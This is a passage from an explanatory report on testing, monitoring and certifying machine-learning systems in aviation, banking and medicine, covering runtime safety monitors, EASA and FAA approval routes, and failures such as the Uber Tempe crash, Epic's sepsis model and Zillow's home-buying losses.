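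The earlier study that divided the inputs into boxes checked the whole of each box, so its guarantee covers continuous inputs. However, it covered only encounters with zero seconds until closest approach and one pair of speeds. Its networks also took up 122 to 218 megabytes, although the stored corrections needed less than 0.2 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues cover eight values of the time until closest approach, also at fixed speeds, and leave the extension to continuous inputs for future work.

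Neither method checks whether the original table is safe. If the table itself gives a bad advisory, a Safety Net will reproduce it.

### Uncertainty estimates for a camera-based landing

A landing camera has no table of correct answers to check the network against, so a monitor needs another sign of error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses both the network's estimate of its uncertainty and the known shape of the runway. The network locates the runway's four corners in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.

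Valentin and colleagues trained their model on 10,093 images and tested it on 1,261. Three versions placed the corners with an average error of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 for versions with a more conventional final layer. They examined one version further and found that its uncertainty estimates were close to the actual errors but slightly too small. They suggest widening the estimates by about 20% for safety-critical use.

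An uncertainty estimate is reliable only on images like those in the training data. On an unfamiliar image, the network can be badly wrong and still report a small uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear in the image from there.
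3. Divide each difference from the prediction by its estimated standard deviation, then square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the predictions if the total is too large.

The corners provide eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements to expose a contradiction. If the errors follow normal curves of the predicted width, the chance that a good image gives a total above *s* is

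e^(−*s*/2)

A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of good images. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the total grows by a factor of 1.44 and the false-alarm rate rises to about 4%. Even 1% would be too high if every rejected image set off an alarm. The network processes at least 30 images a second, so there would be a false alarm about every three seconds if the errors were independent.

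To test the check, Valentin and colleagues altered the network's predictions to place the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, imitating a mistake the network had made. The totals for the altered predictions were clearly separate from those for normal ones. The researchers report no detection or false-alarm rates, tested only this kind of artificial fault, and call for further tests on real images.

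The check is weaker when the errors at different corners are related. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the right one, all four corners would fit together and the check would not detect the mistake. A separate position measurement, such as from satellite navigation, could reveal it.

### Alarms, overrides and shutdown in banks

A bank can usually pause a model, but an aircraft has to keep flying. As part of the monitoring that US guidance calls for, the car lender in the earlier example could set alarms for a large change in its applicants or a rise in early missed payments. Each alarm needs a threshold and a planned response. If a bank checks 200 models a month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will have about 10 false alarms to investigate.

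The bank can respond first by limiting its use of the model. It might let the model approve only small loans, or send applicants near the cut-off to a loan officer.

Manual overrides let staff reverse individual decisions. If loan officers start to override the model much more often, something may have changed. A very low override rate could mean either that the model is right or that officers are accepting whatever it recommends, which is called automation bias. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 34% of respondents chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements.

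A shutdown procedure specifies who can stop the model, how they do it and what replaces it. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that banks must assign this authority before an incident, since a model can repeat a mistake in thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Turning off a fraud detector without a replacement would either let every payment through or block them all. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and each officer can review 30, it needs 34 officers to replace the model. Alternatively, it can return to the old regression with a stricter cut-off.

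Models from outside suppliers are harder to control because the supplier may change them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 35% of respondents said monitoring and detecting drift was the hardest supplier risk to manage. Wolters Kluwer recommends revalidating fraud models whenever detection worsens by a set amount, because criminals can adapt long before an annual review.

In American Banker, Crosman (2026) reported on the same survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 and asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents could choose only one of four answers. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 37.8% and kill-switch procedures by 34.4%, and the headline's 72% is the sum of the two.

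The question asked respondents which of four areas was weakest, not whether their bank had either one. A respondent whose bank had a working switch could still choose that answer, and one whose bank lacked both could choose only one. The percentages also count people, not banks. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer reported the second answer as meaning that kill-switch procedures "aren't in place", which respondents were not asked. If respondents had chosen at random, about half would have picked one of these two answers, so 72% suggests that bankers see them as relative weaknesses, but it does not show how many banks would be unable to stop a faulty model.

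## How aviation authorities turn test evidence into approval

A company that wants to put a trained model on an aircraft first agrees with the aviation authority on what evidence will show that the model meets the rules, then supplies that evidence. For ordinary software, DO-178C already specifies most of this evidence. Trained models had no equivalent standard as of early December 2026. EASA has been writing general guidance, while the FAA has been learning from individual projects.

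### The W-shaped process

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, published as a concept paper, is built around learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, work on new data and be robust.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's process is a W because the developer goes through the V twice. The first V ends with a tested model on the developer's own computers, and the second ends with a tested copy of that model on the aircraft's hardware. The table applies the steps to the runway network.

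| Step | What the developer hands over | Errors this should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety, functional and operational requirements for the learned component, with a record of their review | A missing requirement, such as a limit on how far off the runway's corners may be |
| Operational design domain | A range for each relevant condition, and the links between conditions | Conditions that occur in flight but that nobody planned for, such as blur from a vibrating camera |
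| Data checks | The source of every image, checks on the labels, and evidence that the data are complete and representative and that the test set is independent | Wrong labels, missing conditions, or images that appear in both the training and test sets |
| Training | The network's design and settings, its training curves, and evidence that repeating the training gives a similar result | A network that is too simple, has memorised its examples or did well by luck |
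| Verification of the trained model | Results on the test set, in adverse conditions and on inputs outside the domain | Failures on new images, in fog or snow, or under deliberate manipulation |
| Conversion | A list of every change made to fit the aircraft's computer, with its effect on the model | Accuracy lost by simplifying the network |
| Verification on the aircraft's hardware | Test-set results for the converted model, a comparison with the original, and measurements of speed and memory | Differences in arithmetic, late answers or too little memory |

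The network's domain can be narrower than that of the system around it. Suppose the aircraft is allowed to land in visibility down to 800 metres, but the network is reliable only above 1,500. The developer can set the network's limit at 1,500 metres, and the system then needs another way to guide landings in visibility between 800 and 1,500 metres. EASA also allows the network's range to occasionally be wider than the system needs, if the extra data improve the model.

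To check whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. If the runway network's domain has five conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, and the developer divides each into ten bands, there are 100,000 boxes. A test set of 3,000 images would leave at least 97% of the boxes empty. The developer can use wider bands or collect more images, but someone has to judge how fine the bands should be. The count does not cover anything outside the five conditions, such as the scenery around the runway. EASA acknowledges that this check usually needs extensive expert work.

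A complete dataset can be unrepresentative, for example if it has examples in every category but far too few in the most common ones. Standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness. EASA also warns about errors introduced by equipment, for example when developers collect images with a different camera from the one on the aircraft. It prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data to fill gaps such as flight near the aircraft's limits.

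Training can create requirements that nobody wrote at the start. For instance, the developer may find that the network works only if another program first corrects the brightness of each image. EASA asks developers to pass such requirements back to the safety engineers, because a failure of the brightness program can now make the landing system fail.

The developer must also provide a generalisation bound before testing the model. EASA concedes that these bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests calculating one from a large test set instead, so the developer still relies on counting errors on held-out examples.

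The developer then gives the measured performance to the safety engineers. If they assumed the network would fail on 1 image in 10,000 and it actually fails on 1 in 1,000, they need a better network or more protection around it. EASA considers formal proofs a promising way to show robustness, but notes that current methods cover only small regions around particular inputs.

Converting a model for deployment can introduce errors after it has passed its tests. Engineers often shrink a network by storing its weights less precisely. If they round weights between −1 and 1 to 256 evenly spaced values, each weight changes by up to about 0.004. EASA asks for a tolerance on how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's, but a small numerical difference can still change a decision. If a collision-avoidance network scores a left turn at 6.81 and a right turn at 6.80, a change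 of 0.02 in one score can reverse the advice.

The developer reruns the test set on the aircraft's hardware and checks the results against that tolerance. The worst-case running time also matters, since a network that handles 30 images a second has only about 33 milliseconds for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers cannot confirm the match by checking each hardware or software item separately, so they have to compare the model's behaviour after integrating it into the wider system.

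### Why the first guidance stops at level C

EASA says it will initially accept learned components only if none of their parts is at assurance level A or B, the two highest. Its reasons are that experience with the guidance is still limited and that applicants have no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, the highest level it will accept is D.

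For large aircraft, the usual targets are at most one failure in 100,000 flight hours if the effect is major (level C), one in 10 million if it is hazardous (level B) and one in a billion if it is catastrophic (level A). DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software, but under the zero-failure formula, a tester who tried to demonstrate these targets directly would need 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion hours without a failure. With 100 simulators running day and night, that would take about four months, 34 years and 3,400 years.

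The limit excludes collision avoidance, one of the most studied uses of neural networks in aviation. Collision-avoidance software normally needs level B, so a network like those in HCAS could not yet qualify under this guidance.

EASA also says that developers should not lower the assurance level of individual parts inside a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that being one part of a larger system does not in itself reduce the requirements on a network. The rule does not obviously prevent designers from adding a separate, conventional monitor outside the component, as Fenn and colleagues propose, but the network must still meet every objective for its assigned assurance level.

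### European rules in late 2026

EASA's rules on AI are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that EASA had not yet responded to them.

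A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the first proposal limits how critical an AI system can be and bars safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to train a new version on the ground, introduce it as a documented change and monitor its performance in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits, arguing that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

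EASA assigns each system an AI level, separate from its assurance level, based on how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system helps a person, who makes the decision and carries it out. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, a person monitors the system from a distance or takes no part.

The 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). The consultation ran until August 12. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or supervised Level 3 systems before 2035, and expects approvals for unsupervised systems in 2050.

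The standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International is writing it with EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. Worked examples and other supporting reports are due in mid-2027.

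The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Like EASA's guidance, it stops at level C for aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. For air traffic control systems, which use different grades, the draft includes software at the second-highest of four grades, which EASA's 2024 paper excludes for now.

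Companies can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA can set special conditions for a single project based on the concept papers, and several aircraft and equipment makers have applied this way. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year, but none seems to have been announced.

AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* describes two joint studies by EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the PilotEye traffic detector. One was based on a camera system that guides landings, and the other on a system that spots other aircraft. EASA used the findings in its first guidance for Level 1 systems. The studies showed what evidence a developer of such a system might produce, but they were research projects, not approvals of PilotEye.

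### The FAA's route and its six characteristics

The FAA starts with its existing rules and departs from them only where they clearly don't work. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant record it and the agreed solution in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's plan as a series of small steps, starting with less critical functions and lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

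The FAA separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. Its 2024 web page *Technical Discipline* warns that assuring the safety of systems that keep learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The first approvals will therefore cover only models that stay fixed after training.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects the applicant to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the finished system meets them. The table gives invented examples for a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

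| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data used to build the model | The network gives the same altitude as a trusted calculation in 99% of these cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside | It never recommends an altitude the aircraft cannot reach, and the system hides its advice outside the domain |
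| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, following the advice uses on average at most 0.5% more fuel than the best altitude |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the calculated output is | The fuel figure holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% error in the aircraft's weight changes the advice by at most 1,000 feet |
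| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs | The data include every combination of weight, temperature and wind bands |

A model can do well on one characteristic and badly on another. For example, the network could match the trusted calculation in 99% of cases and still be too sensitive if tiny changes in weight cause large jumps in altitude in some of the other 1%.

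### The Collins cruise-altitude network

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, took a real network of this kind through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot. An ordinary algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow it.

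Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe what happened:

1. Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain.
2. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had selected them, and which tools and settings it had used for training.
3. Collins included test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.
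4. The FAA and Collins agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. It applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment.

Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, said the work with the FAA took more than a year. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" and that the function was not a new capability.

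The network was also an unusually easy case, with two advantages that a camera network at level C would lack. Since it replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any input, much as the HCAS researchers could look up answers in their table. EASA makes an exception for networks of this kind and allows the whole test set to come from a trusted calculation. DO-178C also doesn't specify how much of the code tests must exercise at level D, so the project avoided the problem that a single test can execute all of a network's code.

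An issue paper settles how a company can demonstrate compliance, but the equipment itself still needs approval. The agreement therefore does not show that airlines are using the network, and neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that equipment containing it is in service.

### Whether to judge the process or the finished model

The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model. The dispute affects how much weight an authority should give to records of data and training when the authority also has good measurements of the finished model.

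Supporters of a process standard can argue that final tests miss some errors. At some airports, aircraft must land beyond a marked point partway down the runway. Suppose the people labelling images of these runways mark the start of the pavement instead. If they also label the test set, a network that copies their mistake gets a perfect score. A reviewer who checks the labelling instructions could find the error. Records also help investigators trace a fault after an incident.

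SAE International and EUROCAE argue that their process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. It also leaves the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware in place. Supporters can also cite the safety record of software developed under DO-178C, although people wrote that software's rules and could check them one by one.

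The case for judging the finished model is that a good process can produce a bad network. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can have different failure rates, even though their development records would be almost identical. Only testing each network would show which one to use. Ford makes a related argument in Evans that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software.

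In practice, each side asks for some of the other's evidence. EASA's process includes tests of accuracy, stability and robustness, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as based on performance. Collins gave the FAA details of its training data and methods. At levels C and D, tests of the finished model can support much of the claim if someone has independently checked the test data. At levels A and B, the required failure rates are too low to test directly, and records of a careful process do not establish a failure rate. Approval at those levels will probably need something more, such as proofs about the network or a conventional monitor that can prevent its errors from causing harm.

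Until the authorities agree, a company may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same model. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep useful systems off aircraft. They want both authorities to recognise the joint standard, run pilot projects together and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. In June 2026 the two authorities said their leaders would regularly review progress on routes to certification and on cockpit automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

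## Failures that reached operation after testing

A model can pass its tests, win approval and still fail in use. The public usually learns about such a failure because someone died, investors sued or outside researchers had their own data. Companies rarely publish the faults that testing caught before launch, and unnoticed failures go unreported. The cases below therefore illustrate how faults get past testing, but they cannot be used to estimate how often testing works.

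### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

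| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
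| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her from about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

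Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because its engineers worried about false alarms. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gently before hitting the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The one-second delay probably made less difference than the late prediction. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, a car under that limit that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 miles per hour. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, four times higher, the speed would have been about 23 miles per hour.

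One backup that could have made up for the software's mistakes was the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

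The other backup was the employee, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It also rarely reviewed its video recordings of its drivers. Research cited by the NTSB found that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer.

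Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, covering at most 560,000 miles. That is 0.2% of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a comparison with human drivers' death rate. Driving the route again could reveal common problems but provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

A test designed around people crossing away from crosswalks would have been much cheaper. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained them for this with motorised dummies. Engineers could have sent the same dummies, pushing bicycles, in front of the automated car on a closed course. They could also have compared the software's written requirements with what the drivers reported.

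After the crash, Uber simulated the encounter with newer software, which started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that a simulator could reproduce the situation, but it is weaker evidence that the new software could handle other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew about this one.

### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed and validated the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

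Epic reported ranking scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured a score of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised alerts for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183, or 7%, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

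Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined a correct answer. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics at noon, the order could raise the model's score at 12:15. Counting that score as a success would credit the model for repeating the doctor's judgement. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened.

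Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But the Michigan definition is closer to the model's purpose, because a warning is useful mainly if it comes before the doctor acts.

The model also did badly outside Michigan. External tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Validation at three health systems could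 not establish how the model would work at hundreds of others.

A hospital could have found the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from doctors and counting only the warnings that came before a doctor first responded to the infection. This test doesn't require access to the model's code.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression with fixed weights, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table gives the range across the four systems, with each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

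| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but it still needed local testing. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis occurring in the next 12 hours.

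These results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic warns that the scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version affected deaths, so the evidence shows poor predictions but not how many patients, if any, were harmed. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

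### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, according to Fortune (2021). The company said on its earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021) that it had tested its approach on historical data and in simulations. It aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes.

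In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

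The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes the company sold. Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and said on the call that the errors were larger than the company had modelled as possible.

Buying thousands of homes protects a company from forecasting errors that are independent from home to home, but not from errors that affect every home at once. If each forecast were off by 10% in a random direction, the average error over 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. But if prices across the market rise 5 percentage points less than expected, the company loses about 5% on every home. A test that measures accuracy home by home can miss this risk, just as a bank can underestimate defaults by treating borrowers as independent.

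Investors who sued Zillow allege instead that the company had fallen behind its buying targets and started a programme called Project Ketchup, which raised offers above the prices set by its algorithm and analysts. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington sets out their claim that offers rose by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021. A later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), describes alleged increases of up to 7%.

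Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the changes as manual adjustments to make the pricing algorithms more accurate. The investors' own complaint lends this some support, because in it they say Zillow had concluded that it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. On October 5, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*, 2026). Zillow then agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Todd Bishop, GeekWire, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, 2026). If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to decide which account is right.

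The alleged increases are about as large as the loss, so if the investors are right, the algorithm may not have been the main problem. Testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed that staff were paying more than it recommended. Zillow would have needed to test the whole process, including the manual changes, and to track the gap between its offers and the algorithm's prices.

If the forecasts were at fault, the best check would have been to rerun them for past periods, using only the data available at the time, and measure how far they missed when the market changed direction. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made almost 6% on its homes, well above its target range of plus or minus 2%, and an executive attributed much of this to rising prices. The profit was also a warning, because the forecasts had missed by a wide margin.

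### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on contracts tied to the risk of companies defaulting. The loss involved spreadsheet errors and a statistical risk model, not machine learning, but it is relevant here because the bank's own reviewers had formally approved the model. JPMorgan's management task force published an account of the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March.

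The office used value at risk at the 95% level to measure its risk. In January 2012, its growing positions pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. The bank raised the limit temporarily and approved a new model at the end of the month. The office's value at risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become safer.

Staff ran the new model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula was wrong. It measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

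The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not tell how much of the fall in value at risk came from the error, or when someone had introduced it into the spreadsheet. If that happened after the review, the reviewers could not have caught it. A bank therefore has to check the version in use as well as the one it approved.

The reviewers noticed that the manual process was "error prone" and approved the model on condition that the office automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. They also asked for only limited backtesting. Some bank validators rebuild models independently, and doing so here would probably have exposed the wrong formula when the two versions gave different answers.

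Regular backtesting could have caught the error later. If losses follow a normal curve, halving the limit means they exceed it on about 20% of days instead of 5%, which would show up within a few months. But this check requires accurate daily results, and Senate investigators found that traders had understated their losses.

The bank had other warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. A separate measure put this portfolio's possible losses over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

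### What caused the failures

The January 2025 collision near Washington is a recent case with an official investigation, although the collision-avoidance system involved, TCAS II, does not use machine learning. The table groups the faults in all five cases by cause.

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Uber's software did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks; Epic's test did not require a warning before doctors acted |
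| Conditions outside the design domain | The aircraft near Washington collided below the altitude limit of TCAS II |
| Shifted data | House prices moved differently from Zillow's forecasts; Epic's model met different patients at each hospital |
| Faulty implementation | JPMorgan's spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of an average |
| People relying on the output | Uber's driver watched a video while the car drove itself |
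| Warnings overruled | JPMorgan kept trading despite breached limits and a forecast of a $6.3 billion loss |

Most failures had more than one cause. In Tempe, the missing requirement would have mattered less if the driver had been watching the road. The crash took place inside the system's operational design domain, because Uber had mapped the route, allowed testing at night and set a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour, which the car had not exceeded. A system can therefore be unsafe inside its domain if the requirements leave out something that happens there.

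Zillow's failure comes closest to one that testing could not have found. No test in the summer of 2021 could have established what buyers would pay that autumn. Tests on past data could have estimated how large the errors might be, though a market can move in ways it never has before.

The fault in Epic's sepsis model was easy to find with a definition of sepsis other than the developer's. After the Michigan team published its results, hospitals that kept the first version had reason to check it on their own patients. The model's performance varied so much between hospitals that some may have checked it and found that it worked well enough.

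People at JPMorgan had found signs of trouble and carried on. Uber also knew about the hazard, but relied on the drivers it had trained to deal with it. The altitude limit of TCAS II was part of its published design. More testing would have helped little in these three cases unless someone with the authority to change the system or stop using it had acted on the results.

A company can limit how much it loses before it discovers a fault that testing could not detect. Even without a better forecast, Zillow could have bought fewer homes until it had sold more of those it owned and compared the sale prices with its predictions.

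## Whether testing lowers the number of incidents

To find out whether testing prevents incidents, researchers would have to compare how many incidents occurred in use among similar systems that received different amounts of testing. They would also have to adjust for how much people use each system. If a device in 1,000 hospitals causes ten incidents a year and a device in 10 hospitals causes one, the first causes more incidents but only a tenth as many per hospital.

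A fair comparison also has to account for risk. Developers usually test most where a failure would do the most harm, so heavily tested systems could have worse incidents than lightly tested ones even if testing works. Comparisons can also make testing look more effective than it is, because a careful company may both test more and hire better engineers, and the engineers would then account for part of its low incident rate.

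The number of faults found before release is weaker evidence that testing prevents incidents, because many of those faults would never have hurt anyone. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a language model used in 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged that it had given harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final medical record. Yet in a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients, the tool did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to it.

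### The record of certified aircraft software

Airliners have carried software developed under DO-178 or its later versions since the 1980s. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) examined the record under DO-178B, the version before DO-178C. By then, investigators had not blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service, but software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents.

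Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down because the sensor gave false readings. Whether software error caused the crashes depends on the definition of error, since the code did what its requirements specified.

They fit a pattern Rushby had already noticed, in which essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that the standard is good at catching coding mistakes, which is less useful for a trained model because it has no hand-written rules to check.

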